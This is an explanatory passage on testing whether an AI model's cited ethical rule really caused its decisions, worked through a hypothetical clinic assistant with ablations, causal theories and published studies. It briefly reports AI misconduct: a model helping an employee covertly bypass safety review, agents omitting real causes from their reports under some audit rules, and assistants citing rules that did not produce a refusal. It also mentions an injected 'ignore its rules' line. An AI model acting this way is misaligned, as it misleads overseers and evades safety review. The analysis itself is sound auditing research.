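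Suppose instead that pulling the lever kills both people. Each death is now a sufficient reason to forbid it, but neither is necessary, because the other would be enough. Every necessary reason is now an "or" statement, such as "pulling the lever causes the first death or the second." HERA normally looks for a fact that is both necessary and part of a sufficient reason, because such facts make short explanations, but here there is none.

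*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to robots' plans. One of its principles forbids any plan that contains a bad action. If a plan has one good action and two bad ones, a robot could truthfully explain that the plan is impermissible because of the first bad action. But if the user removed only that action, the plan would still be impermissible. The necessary reason includes both bad actions, so the user knows what to change.

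The clinic could use the same calculation. Suppose its module also contains a rule to refuse anyone whose identity staff have not verified, and nobody has verified the employer. The module then refuses if

(health information ∧ third party ∧ no consent) ∨ identity not verified.

If the assistant cites only the confidentiality rule, the employer will expect a signed consent form to change the answer. The formula shows that the form wouldn't change it unless the clinic also verified his identity. The engineers can work this out without running the assistant 100 times, and chance doesn't affect the result.

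The calculation explains only the module's verdict and takes the facts and values in the formula as given. Under Lindner and Möllney's deontological principle, which depends only on whether an action is bad in itself, pulling the lever is permissible because they gave the act a neutral value. They note that many textbooks say deontology forbids it, and that a modeller could get that verdict by giving the act a negative value. The calculation can also be slow. Explaining a verdict under the principle of double effect, which treats harm as a means differently from harm as a side effect, took several minutes on a desktop computer.

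### Switching off a rule, a module or the enforcement step

Formal reasons and traces describe the rule layer. To find out whether that layer affects what the whole system does, engineers have to disable a single rule, the whole module, or only the step that enforces the module's verdict.

For GRACE, anyone can work out by hand the effect of removing a single default. The table applies Jahn and colleagues' rules to the message in which the patient asks the assistant not to intervene.

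| Default removed | What the Moral Module then permits | Can the assistant report the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reporting the risk, or following the wish | Yes, if the Decision-Making Module chooses to |
| Privacy | Reporting the risk, or following the wish | Yes, if the Decision-Making Module chooses to |
| Wishes | Reporting the risk | Yes, and it has to |
| Reporting | Protecting the location, or following the wish | No |

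A call to the emergency services would depend on the reporting default, because the Guard would block the call without it, but the default would not require the call. An engineer who ran only this ablation might report that the default produced the decision, and one who looked only at the choice between two permitted actions might report that the learned component did. An accurate report would include both the default's role in permitting the call and the learned component's role in choosing it.

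Removing the Moral Module is a different test from removing the Guard, because the Moral Module supplies both the information about what is permitted to the Decision-Making Module and the list that the Guard checks against. If decisions changed when engineers removed the Moral Module but not when they removed only the Guard, the rules would be working mainly by guiding the learned component. If removing the Guard changed many decisions, the learned component must often propose actions that the rules forbid.

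Some rule layers have no enforcement step. In Dyoub and colleagues' prototype, the program evaluates an answer after the customer has received it and only alerts the chat agent. Deleting the rule about slogans would change the program's verdict but not the customer's answer. A trace from such a system can contain a correct ethical verdict that had no effect on the answer it concerns.

Ablations can also trigger other parts of a system. GRACE's Guard passes an action only if it belongs to a permitted type. On a literal reading, if engineers removed the Moral Module and sent the Guard an empty list, the Guard would block everything. The flip rate might be very high, but it would not be evidence about the moral rules. A better ablation would send a list that permits every action. In Dyoub and colleagues' prototype, when a missing rule leaves the program without a verdict, it requests a label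 from a human expert and learns a new rule. Engineers who delete a rule should first turn off this learning, or the program may replace the rule.

Jahn and colleagues report no ablation of GRACE. They have two proof-of-concept programs and are developing a full version. They plan to measure how much moral guidance reduces the agent's performance, how reliably the agent keeps to its constraints, and how good its justifications are. The performance measure would presumably need a version without the guidance, but none of the planned measures would test whether a given default produced a given decision.

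### Published ablations

In *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) removed parts of a comparable system, L4M, which predicts the outcome of Chinese criminal cases. Two language models, one instructed as prosecutor and the other as defence lawyer, extract facts and propose which laws apply. Another model translates their output into logic. Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, then tests which laws fit the facts, and a further model writes the verdict.

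The formal step had a large effect on L4M's output. Disabling Z3 cut the F1 score for general provisions, such as those on repeat offending, from 0.35 to 0.15. F1 is high when a system finds most of the right provisions and adds few wrong ones. The score for specific offences fell from 0.75 to 0.65, and the average error in the predicted sentence rose from 17.3 to 25.3 months.

The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Without Z3, L4M did slightly worse than GPT-4o alone, which scored 0.18 on general provisions with an average sentencing error of 24.7 months. But L4M ran mostly on o4-mini, a smaller model that scored only 0.06 alone, so this comparison also reflects a difference in models. Claude 4 Sonnet alone had an average sentencing error of 16.0 months, slightly smaller than the complete L4M's.

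Chen and colleagues also added new facts to case descriptions so that different laws would apply. L4M identified 56.3 per cent of the affected laws, and DeepSeek V3, a language model with no rule module, identified 55.9 per cent. A formal rule can't respond to a fact that the language model fails to extract, and Chen and colleagues note that this test still depends on how accurate the extraction is.

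One L4M case resembles GRACE's choice between two permitted actions. A man with earlier drug convictions had sold two grams of methamphetamine and some tablets. Z3 checked the trafficking rules from the most to the least severe. It rejected those for large quantities, medium quantities, and small quantities with serious circumstances, then accepted the one for small quantities without them, which allows up to three years in prison. L4M's sentence was two years, and the real court's was one year and two months. The trace explains why the sentence could not exceed three years, but not why it was two.

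*ETHICMIND* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a looser kind of rule layer in a dialogue system that calls a language model three times for each reply. The first call assesses the ethical risk and the user's emotions and writes a few "rules of thumb" for the situation. The second plans a strategy, and the third writes the reply. The model writes new rules at every turn, so they are not fixed in advance or applied by logic.

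Deng and colleagues ran the system on 298 dialogues, with and without the rules of thumb, and had GPT-4o score the replies, including for ethical guidance.

| Underlying model | Model alone | Full EthicMind | EthicMind without rules of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.83 | 7.31 | 6.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.56 | 6.67 | 5.92 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.84 | 7.03 | 6.58 |

Without the rules, ethical guidance scores fell for all three models. Overall scores, which also cover empathy, tone and engagement, fell by only 0.04 to 0.13. Empathy scores rose slightly for both Llama models, so the rules may have made their replies a little colder.

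For Llama-3-8B, removing the rules from EthicMind lowered the ethical guidance score by 0.75, though the full system scored only 0.11 higher than the model alone. The rest of EthicMind apparently made ethical guidance worse without the rules to compensate. An ablation measures what a part contributes to the system around it, which can be much more than the whole system adds to a plain model.

### Delphi and its moral graph

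Both studies removed a part that affects every case, so neither could show what a single principle does. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a hybrid in which individual principles are easier to identify. The researchers trained Delphi, a language model, on 1.7 million moral judgments, mostly by people in the United States. It often judged everyday situations as people do but could make mistakes that people rarely make.

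The hybrid version collects many judgments about each situation in a "moral constraint graph". Some come from Delphi, which judges the situation as a whole, several paraphrases of it, and its parts. Others come from symbolic rules based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten principles of common morality, such as "do not kill". The program marks every pair of judgments that conflict logically. It then chooses which judgments to keep so as to maximise

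total weight of the judgments kept + number of conflicts in which it drops at least one side,

and takes a majority vote among those it keeps. Delphi's judgments of the whole situation and its paraphrases each have a weight of 3, and all the others have a weight of 1.

The hybrid was 3.7 per cent more accurate than Delphi alone on morally charged situations that Delphi had found difficult, but 2.0 per cent less accurate on ordinary test cases. This comparison tests the whole graph, which adds paraphrases and a vote as well as moral principles, so the gain might come from asking Delphi the same question in several ways.

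The example of "mass genocide for greater good" shows how little a single principle might matter. Delphi alone classified it as neutral, and the hybrid classified it as negative. "Do not kill" contributed two negative judgments, because the program applied it both to the whole situation and to one of its parts. If an engineer removed both, seven negative judgments would remain, against one neutral and one positive. Two of the seven are Delphi's own judgments of paraphrases, each with a weight of 3. The verdict would almost certainly stay negative, so if the hybrid cited "do not kill", it would be citing a principle whose removal would not change the verdict. Removing only one of the two judgments would be a weaker test, since the principle would still be in the graph.

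### Rerunning one decision

Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in averages such as EthicMind's scores. If removing the rules of thumb made 50 replies better and 50 worse by the same amount, the average would not change.

Like a flip rate, an average can't show whether the rules changed a particular decision. That requires a rerun with everything before the decision kept the same. Deng and colleagues' test was not designed for this. Its simulated user reworded each message based on the conversation so far, so different versions of EthicMind could receive different messages. To test one reply, an engineer would freeze the conversation at that point and generate only the next reply, with and without the rules.

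A separate module allows a tighter control, because the clinic's engineers can take the facts from the trace of the employer's refusal and feed them to every version of the rule module. Differences in how the language model reads the file then can't affect the results.

Suppose they first run each version 100 times, with the language model reading the message from scratch each time, as it does in normal use.

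| Version | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Complete assistant | 99 |
| Confidentiality rule switched off | 91 |
| Whole rule module switched off | 90 |
| Module runs, but the assistant ignores its verdict | 90 |

The module accounts for about 9 refusals in 100, and nearly all of these depend on the confidentiality rule. The last two rows match because the clinic's module, unlike GRACE's, sends nothing to the learned component and can affect the decision only through its verdict.

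The engineers can therefore learn more from the traces than from the totals. Each trace of the complete assistant contains both verdicts, provided the assistant doesn't stop at the first refusal. The rule for combining them is simple, so the engineers can work out for any run what the assistant would have done without the module. Suppose the 100 traces divide as follows.

| | Learned component refuses | Learned component would disclose |
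|---|---|---|
| **Rule module refuses** | 81 | 9 |
| **Rule module permits disclosure** | 9 | 1 |

In 9 of the 99 refusals, only the rule module blocked disclosure, so a citation of the confidentiality rule would very probably be accurate. In another 9, the module had permitted disclosure, so the citation would be false. In the remaining 81, both parts of the system returned a refusal, so switching off either one would not have changed the decision.

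## What if the rule and the learned judgment would each have produced the decision?

In most of the clinic's traced runs, the rule module and the learned component both returned a refusal. Removing either one alone would not have changed the outcome, so a tester might conclude that neither had caused the refusal.

Removing both parts gives a very different result. The engineers set up four versions of the assistant, one for each combination of active and inactive parts, and send the employer's message through each version 100 times. The refusal rates differ slightly from those in earlier batches because of chance.

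| | Learned component active | Learned component inactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule module active** | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| **Rule module inactive** | 0.93 | 0.02 |

With both parts switched off, the assistant withheld the diagnosis twice, perhaps because it couldn't find the diagnosis in the file. Switching off the rule module alone lowers the refusal rate by 0.06, and switching off the learned component alone lowers it by 0.09. Switching off both lowers it by 0.97, compared with the 0.15 expected if the separate effects added up.

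The rule's effect therefore depends on what else is active. The rule raises the refusal rate by 0.06 when the learned component is active and by 0.88 when it is not. The smaller figure measures how often the rule changes the decision in the assistant as built, and the larger one measures what the rule can do alone. If a clinic published only the smaller figure, its rule would look almost useless, but publishing only the larger would suggest that the assistant discloses diagnoses whenever the rule is missing. Studies that keep only cases where deleting a rule changed the verdict exclude decisions like this one.

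Engineers can't always measure all four rates. The clinic's learned component returns a separate verdict, which the engineers can easily ignore. When the rules were in the system prompt, the same network read the rule and had learned tendencies about privacy, so the engineers couldn't have removed the tendencies without affecting how it read the rule. They could have substituted a model without safety training, but that model might also have read the rule differently.

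### Which part acted

Either overdetermination or preemption can produce these four rates. In overdetermination, two causes both operate and each is sufficient, as when two simultaneous shots are each fatal. In preemption, one cause produces the outcome and stops a second cause that would otherwise have produced it. For example, someone stabs and poisons a man, who dies of the stab wound before the poison takes effect. In both examples, removing only one of the causes would not have saved the victim.

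In software, the order of operation decides which history occurred. The clinic could have built its assistant in any of three ways.

| Design | Order of operation | Trace for the employer's message | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Both parts run, and the assistant refuses if either does | Rule module: refuse. Learned component: refuse. | Overdetermination |
| Rule-first | The rule module runs, and a refusal ends the process | Rule module: refuse. Learned component: did not run. | The rule preempted the learned component |
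| Draft-first | The language model drafts a reply, and a guard applies the rule to any draft that discloses information | Draft: refusal. Guard: nothing to block. | The learned component preempted the rule |

All three designs refuse whenever either part would refuse, so they give the same four refusal rates. Rerunning them with parts switched off can't tell them apart, however many times it is done, but a trace that records the order of the steps can.

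Suppose the assistant cites the confidentiality rule whenever it refuses this message. In the rule-first design, the rule module produces about 90 of every 99 refusals, so the citation is usually right. In the draft-first design, the citation is usually wrong, because the language model has usually declined already and the guard produces only about 6 of every 99 refusals. This assumes that the language model doesn't also have the rule in its prompt. If it does, the rule may have contributed to the draft's refusal, and the trace won't show how much.

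A complete record does not always identify a cause. *What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) points out that engineers could record every parameter and state of AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go, and still struggle to explain why it chose a particular move. The clinic's trace is more useful because it has only a few entries, each naming a step whose role the engineers already know.

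### Theories of causation

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried for decades to define when one event causes another in a particular case. Their theories lead to different conclusions about whether the rule caused the clinic's refusal, so an auditor who reports that it did may be relying on one theory without knowing it.

Lewis held that one event causes another if the second counterfactually depends on the first, or if a chain of such dependences connects them. In the rule-first design, such a chain connects the rule to the refusal. The rule module ends the process before it sends the refusal, so by then no other part can refuse. The refusal therefore depends on the module sending it, which in turn depends on the rule. The parallel design has no such chain for either part, because every step after the two verdicts would have happened with only one of them.

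Tracing chains of dependence can also make too many things count as causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) retells an example by the philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. Something similar could happen at the clinic if the employer added a line telling the assistant to ignore its rules, a filter deleted the line, and the assistant refused. The refusal would depend on the deletion, and the deletion on the line, but the line would not have caused the refusal.

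Another approach looks for a set of conditions that together guarantee the outcome. The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed such an account in 1965, and the legal scholar Richard Wright later developed one for courts. Under Wright's test, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. For the clinic, one such set is the rule, the request for health information, the third party and the missing consent. Leaving chance aside, these are together enough for a refusal. The other three would not be enough without the rule, so the rule is a cause. The learned component's tendency to protect privacy is also a cause, as part of a different set.

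In the rule-first design, a careless use of the test would still count the learned tendency as a cause, because the tendency and the message together would have been enough for a refusal. Engineers can avoid this by putting only events that happened into each set. This excludes "the learned component returned a refusal", because the component never ran.

### Halpern and Pearl's definitions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl write a system as a set of equations and define causes within it. Let *R* be 1 if the rule module returns a refusal, *L* be 1 if the learned component does, and *D* be 1 if the assistant refuses. For the parallel design, the equation is

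*D* = *R* ∨ *L*,

where ∨ means "or". On the employer's message, all three equal 1.

Halpern and Pearl's original definition lets an analyst imagine that other things had also been different before testing for dependence. In *Causes and Explanations*, they apply it to a forest fire that two arsonists start with a match each, when either match would have been enough. If the second match had not been lit, the forest would not have burned without the first, so the first match is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the second. For the clinic, the analyst imagines that the learned component had permitted disclosure (*L* = 0). The refusal then depends on the rule, so the rule is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the learned component. The definition needs limits on what an analyst may imagine, or almost anything could count as a cause. According to *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013),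 getting those limits right is a large part of the difficulty.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, made the limits stricter. The analyst may hold other variables fixed, but only at the values they actually had. A factor, or a group of factors, is then a cause if it meets three conditions:

1. The factor and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing the factor changes the outcome, with some set of other variables (possibly none) held at their actual values.
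3. No smaller part of the factor meets the first two conditions.

In the parallel design, the actual value of *L* is 1, so changing *R* to 0 leaves *D* at 1, and the rule alone is not a cause. Changing both *R* and *L* to 0 changes *D*, so the pair is the cause and the rule is only "part of a cause".

An auditor who writes "the rule caused this refusal" would be right under the original definition and wrong under the modified one. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause under the modified definition, and he proves that every such part is a cause under the original. The definitions also agree whenever removing a single factor changes the outcome, so they give the same answer for runs in which only the rule module refused.

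The rule-first design needs one more variable. Let *S* be 1 if the learned component would refuse this message when asked. It runs only if the rule module has not refused, so

*L* = *S* ∧ ¬*R* and *D* = *R* ∨ *L*,

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". On the employer's message, *R* and *S* are 1 and *L* is 0. If the analyst holds *L* at 0 and changes *R* to 0, *D* becomes 0, so the rule is a cause by itself. Changing *S* makes no difference, because the rule module still refuses, so the learned tendency is not a cause. In the draft-first design, the same reasoning makes the learned component the cause.

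| Account | Parallel design | Rule-first design |
|---|---|---|
| Simple dependence | Neither part is a cause | Neither part is a cause |
| Lewis's chains | Neither part is a cause | The rule is the cause |
| Necessary element of a sufficient set | Both parts are causes | The rule is the cause, if the sets contain only events that happened |
| Original Halpern–Pearl definition | Both parts are causes | The rule is the cause |
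| Modified definition | The pair is the cause, and each part is part of it | The rule is the cause |

The engineers can also use the modified definition to choose which of their four rates to compare. In the rule-first design, the learned component did not run, so they should keep it inactive and switch off the rule, which lowers the refusal rate from 0.90 to 0.02. In the parallel design, the learned component also refused, so they should keep that refusal in place, and switching off the rule then changes nothing. They need the trace to know which comparison applies.

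Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, objects that this way of handling preemption relies on an impossible situation. In the rule-first design, the learned component always runs when the rule module doesn't refuse, so a situation in which neither acts could never arise in the assistant as built. He thinks it is simpler and better to treat the fact that the learned component returned no refusal as evidence that it contributed nothing.

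From this he concludes that preemption requires proof. An analyst should count any factor that would have been enough for the outcome as a cause, unless there is separate evidence that something blocked it. If a clinic has no traces, the analyst would then treat the rule and the learned component as joint causes. That seems too generous to a clinic defending its own citation, because the clinic decides whether to keep the traces that might prove it wrong.

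### Unequal contributions

Some systems add up several risk scores and refuse once the total passes a threshold. In Dyrkolbotn's main example, which has the same structure, Jane gives Bob half of a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a full lethal dose, and he dies. On Wright's test, only Julie is a cause, because Jane's dose could kill Bob only in combination with Julie's, which was enough by itself. Halpern's modified definition gives the same result. Under the earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions, Jane is also a cause.

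Dyrkolbotn shows that the modified definition gives strange results here. If Julie's only options were half a dose or a whole one, Jane becomes part of the cause, even though both women act exactly as before. Jane also becomes part of the cause if two other people each give Bob 99 per cent of a lethal dose, even though her share of the poison is then smaller. He prefers to count anything that contributed to the outcome as a cause.

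Suppose the clinic's assistant refused whenever a message scored at least 1 point, and the confidentiality rule added 0.5 points while the learned component added 1. Whether the rule was a cause of the refusal would depend on which theory of causation is used. An auditor could avoid that dispute by reporting the scores and the threshold.

There may be no definition of causation that settles such cases. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, and that the best anyone can do is show that it is useful. Albantakis and colleagues complain that researchers tend to propose a definition that fits the known examples and then amend it when a new example doesn't fit, so nobody can be confident about untested cases. Their own account treats a combination of factors as a possible cause in its own right, which suits the parallel design.

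### Redundant causes inside neural networks

The clinic's rule module and learned component are separate programs, so engineers know where to look for redundancy. A single neural network can contain many unlabelled parts with similar effects. Mueller argues that researchers who ablate one part at a time will systematically miss some of the causes of the network's output.

He describes two neurons that both excite a third. Either one alone raises the third neuron's activity almost to its maximum, so the two together raise it only slightly more. Removing only one therefore has little effect, and a researcher who removes them one at a time may conclude that neither matters.

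Networks also show preemption. Some contain backup parts that contribute little until a researcher removes the main one, and this self-repair can hide the main part's effect. Mueller thinks preemption is easier to uncover than overdetermination, because researchers can remove the parts they have already found and see what takes over. With overdetermination, removing one part doesn't change the output, so researchers may have to test combinations of parts.

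He recommends testing in both directions, by switching a part off when it is active and switching it on when it is not. The clinic's engineers did something similar when they compared the assistant with no active parts to the assistant with only the rule module active. Turning the rule module on raised refusals from 0.02 to 0.90. Switching it off in the complete assistant would not have revealed this effect.

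Mueller admits that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Redundancy was common, but when parts had similar effects, those effects usually added together, so researchers could detect each part by its own effect. His warning about overdetermination was therefore partly a prediction.

Later experiments give mixed evidence on how much single removals miss. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), removing any one of the units tested barely changed a model's predictions, but removing a whole block of them had a larger effect than the separate removals added together. The paper calls this "redundancy, not irrelevance" and recommends removing a feature from every unit that carries it. By contrast, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found almost no compact backup when the search was repeated after removing the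 main circuit for distinguishing living from non-living things in four models, though a backup could still be spread thinly over many parts of the network.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) turns Mueller's suggestion about preemption into a procedure that first removes the parts already known to matter, then ranks the others by how much their ablation effects grow. In the clinic's table, this procedure would quickly identify the learned component, because removing it lowers the refusal rate by 0.09 when the rule module is active and by 0.91 when the module is not.

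### A graded score

Halpern's definition gives a yes-or-no answer, and checking it means trying every combination of factors to change and variables to hold fixed. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full search with random sampling and the yes-or-no answer with a score.

The main example resembles the rule-first design. A bank checks the credit of male applicants only and rejects everyone else. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still rejected her. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her because she is a woman. So neither factor passes the simple test, although the bank never looked at her credit. Her sex does show up as the cause if we hold fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check, because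 a man who had not failed one would have got the loan.

To score a factor such as gender, the method repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw the chance events, such as whether the bank happens to run a check.
2. Pick at random a set of factors that includes gender, and a set of other variables to hold fixed.
3. Run the causal model with the factors at their actual values, and again with different ones.
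4. Count a success if the outcome stays the same in the first run and changes in the second.

The researchers tried this on a probabilistic version of the bank example, in which the bank checks the credit of 20 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men. A score based on Pearl's earlier work, which holds nothing fixed, gave Alice's credit 0.18 and her gender 0.045. The new method gave her gender 0.263 and her credit 0.199. This order is correct, but the gap is small. Credit keeps a substantial score because the bank might have checked it. If the bank's records show that it did not, they are better evidence about Alice's case than the score is.

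SHAP, a widely used method for dividing a prediction among its inputs, would explain the clinic's refusal poorly. It averages the effects of adding each part first and last, which gives the rule module (0.88 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.47 and the learned component (0.91 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.50. These scores depend only on the four refusal rates, so they would be the same for all three designs, including the draft-first one, where the guard rarely acts.

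Urbaniak and colleagues tested their method on an artificial model in which they knew which factors were necessary, overdetermined, preempted or irrelevant. They report that it passed all ten checks, but they had dropped two others that it did not pass. One of these tested preemption by requiring a factor's score to rise clearly once nothing blocked it. The score rose from 0.112 when the factor was blocked to 0.250 when it was active, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the active score exceeded the noise threshold of 0.151, so the method did separate the two cases, but narrowly.

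The method can handle larger problems than an exact search can. On a problem built from many copies of a preemption case, an exact search ran out of time at about 17 variables, while sampling continued to between 73 and 145. Sampling picked the right cause more than 85 per cent of the time up to about 60 variables.

The clinic doesn't need this method because it has few variables, and the exact definition is easy to apply to them. For a larger system, the method needs a causal model that engineers can run, and any mistakes in that model carry over to the results. The results also depend on what the analyst holds fixed. With nothing held fixed, the method ranked Alice's credit above her gender. An analyst who didn't hold fixed whether the learned component ran could make the same mistake about the clinic.

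### Mixed motives

Moral philosophers have discussed the same problem in people. Kant held that an action has moral worth only if the person does it from duty, so a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business earns no moral credit. But a shopkeeper might have both motives, each strong enough alone to keep the prices fair. In 1979 Richard Henson suggested that such an action can still have moral worth if the sense of duty was present and would have been enough. He compared this kind of praise to a fitness report, which records that someone is in good condition, rather than a citation for winning a battle against temptation. By the fitness-report standard, the clinic's rule module does well, since it refuses 90 times in 100 on its own.

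Barbara Herman objected in 1981 that a motive may be enough to produce an action only because circumstances are favourable. The shopkeeper's sense of duty might keep him honest while honesty is also profitable, but not once it loses him money. In her view, moral worth depends on the motive the person acted on, and other inclinations may be present as long as the person does not act on them.

Her worry applies most clearly to a rule in a system prompt. A network that already tends to protect privacy may readily follow a privacy rule, but the same rule might have little effect after an update that made the network more likely to disclose private information. A separate module depends less on those tendencies, though it still relies on the language model to read the facts.

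American courts had a more practical reason to deal with mixed motives, because they had to decide who should win. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). Doyle, a teacher without tenure, had told a radio station about his school's new dress code for teachers. He had also argued with colleagues and made obscene gestures at students. When the school board declined to rehire him, its letter mentioned both the radio call and the gestures.

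The trial court found that the US Constitution protected the call as free speech. Because the call had played a "substantial part" in the decision, the court ordered the board to reinstate him with back pay. The Supreme Court held that a substantial part was not enough to justify that order. Once an employee shows that protected conduct was a motivating factor, the court must ask whether the employer has proved that it would more probably than not have made the same decision anyway. Lawyers call this the same-decision defence.

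The test requires evidence of what the board would have done. Showing that it could lawfully have dismissed Doyle is not enough. Similarly, a clinic could not defend a refusal merely by pointing out that its rule justified one.

Suppose the employer showed that the learned component had refused partly because his name sounded foreign. The clinic could reply that its rule module alone refuses the same message 90 times in 100, which is good evidence that the assistant would have refused anyway. A court might accept a defence like this, although Doyle's case concerned a public employer and free speech. The learned component would still have discriminated, and it might do so again on a request that no rule forbids.

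The same-decision test also assigns the burden of proof, which the theories of causation don't. Doyle had to show that the protected call was a motivating factor, and the board then had to show that it would have made the same decision without it. This seems sensible for AI systems too, because the clinic holds the traces and can rerun the assistant, while the employer can only read the refusal.

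### What the clinic can say

"The assistant refused because of the confidentiality rule" is true in the rule-first design, incomplete in the parallel design and usually false in the draft-first design. For the employer's message, the engineers could write one of these instead:

- **Parallel:** "The confidentiality rule and the assistant's learned judgment each returned a refusal. Either would have been enough."
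- **Rule-first:** "The confidentiality rule produced the refusal. Without the rule, the assistant would very probably have refused anyway."
- **Draft-first:** "The assistant's learned judgment produced the refusal. If it had tried to disclose the diagnosis, the confidentiality rule would very probably have stopped it."
- **No trace:** "The rule and the learned judgment would each very probably have been enough. The clinic does not know which one produced the refusal."

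Whether a statement like this is enough depends on who is asking. A patient who wants to know that her records are safe may not care which part of the system refused. She is better off with two safeguards, and she needs evidence that each works alone. The clinic should collect that evidence again whenever it updates the language model.

The clinic's managers need to know more because they may want to change what the assistant does. Their rule can make the assistant refuse but can't make it disclose. If they rewrote the rule to allow disclosure to employers, the learned component would still refuse about nine times in ten.

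The employer needs the fullest explanation. Even in the rule-first design, where the citation is accurate, it would lead him to think a signed consent form would change the answer. When the engineers put one in the patient's file, the assistant still refused 90 times in 100. An explanation useful to him would have to mention every part of the system that would have refused, including any that never ran.

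The clinic can find this out for each decision with little extra work. In the rule-first design, it could send the refusal, then run the learned component and record its verdict. The verdict would come too late to affect the decision, but the engineers would know what the learned component did with this particular message, whereas reruns give them only a rate.

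## Does the principle predict the system's decisions in other cases?

The employer's message is a poor test of whether the assistant follows the confidentiality rule, because the rule and the learned component both favour refusing it. Messages for which the two favour different responses are better tests. Saying that the rule decided this case suggests that it will also decide other cases it covers, so the engineers can work out what the rule requires in those cases and check whether the assistant does it. This test covers requests from many people about many things, whereas editing one message changes a single request.

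### Choosing the cases

A useful sample includes four kinds of case:

- Clear applications, where all the rule's conditions hold. A newspaper asks for a patient's test results.
- Exceptions, where the rule itself lifts the ban. A patient has signed a form that lets the clinic send her results to her insurer.
- Near misses, which resemble applications but fall outside the rule. An employer asks which vaccines the clinic recommends for staff who travel.
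- Diverging cases, where the cited rule and a rival rule give different answers.

The engineers need some idea of what else could explain the decision before they can write cases where the principle and the other explanations predict different decisions. Earlier tests suggest some explanations, since editing the employer's message showed that the assistant responds much more to who is asking than to consent. Other lines in the system prompt are also worth checking. Karvonen and colleagues traced one model's willingness to help an employee covertly bypass safety review to a line that told it to be "direct, honest, and bold".

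Engineers should write down the decision each rule implies before they run the assistant, or they may be tempted to reinterpret the rule to fit the results. They should also write many different messages of each kind instead of repeating one. Even if the assistant follows the rule on all 20 of 20 different messages, it could plausibly break the rule on up to 14 per cent of similar ones.

Some of the cases should vary facts that the cited rule doesn't mention, such as the employer's name. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) explains why the choice of these facts shouldn't depend on the system's explanation. A simulated agent that responded rationally to the audit left real causes out of its reports when the auditor's checks depended on which factors the agent reported. The agent reported truthfully once the auditor guaranteed every factor a minimum level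 of checking. Real language models shifted in the same direction, strongly when the researchers spelled out the incentives and weakly over repeated rounds.

### Rules that fit the same decisions

Suppose the assistant has refused 500 employers who asked for a diagnosis without the patient's consent. The refusals all fit the confidentiality rule, but they also fit the rules "never tell employers anything about health" and "give medical details to nobody but the patient".

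Many other rules also fit the 500 refusals. The confidentiality rule has three yes-or-no conditions, so there are 2³ = 8 kinds of request. A rule that uses only these conditions gives one of two answers, refuse or allow, for each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The 500 refusals fix the answer for one kind, which leaves 128 rules.

Cases where the two rules require different decisions give much stronger evidence than cases where they agree. Suppose an assistant follows either the confidentiality rule or the employer rule, and obeys that rule 95 per cent of the time. When both rules require a refusal, a refusal is equally likely under each, so even 500 refusals leave the odds between the rules unchanged. When an employer asks and the patient has consented, only the employer rule requires a refusal, so a refusal has a probability of 0.95 under that rule and 0.05 under the confidentiality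 rule. One such refusal favours the employer rule by 19 to 1.

The clinic's engineers write 20 messages of each of five kinds and run each message five times.

| Request for a diagnosis | Confidentiality rule | "Never tell employers" | "Nobody but the patient" | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer, no consent | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | 0.99 |
| Landlord, no consent | Refuse | Disclose | Refuse | 0.98 |
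| Employer, consent on file | Disclose | Refuse | Refuse | 0.90 |
| Patient's sister, consent on file | Disclose | Disclose | Refuse | 0.86 |
| The patient | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose | 0.10 |

Only the rule "nobody but the patient" fits all five rows. The landlord's requests count against the employer rule, and both rows with consent on file count against the confidentiality rule. All three rules fit the first and last rows, so those rows can't distinguish between them.

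The confidentiality rule may still have produced the refusal to the original employer, as it usually does in the rule-first design. But even then, citing the rule would poorly predict what the assistant does once a patient consents. The rule module then permits disclosure, but the learned component, which is mainly what "nobody but the patient" describes, usually refuses anyway.

### A stated reason as a commitment

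An employer whose request fails despite a signed consent form can fairly complain that the clinic gave a rule and didn't follow it, even if he knows nothing about the software. *Before Normative and Moral Alignment* develops a similar idea for models that justify their decisions with a diagram of causes and effects. It treats the diagram as a "public causal contract", which need not describe the true causes in the world or the model's hidden computation.

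The diagram specifies which facts may influence the model's decision, which facts are irrelevant, and which evidence arrives too late to count. A model follows the diagram if its later decisions, made without the diagram in its input, are consistent with these specifications, apart from ordinary variation between runs.

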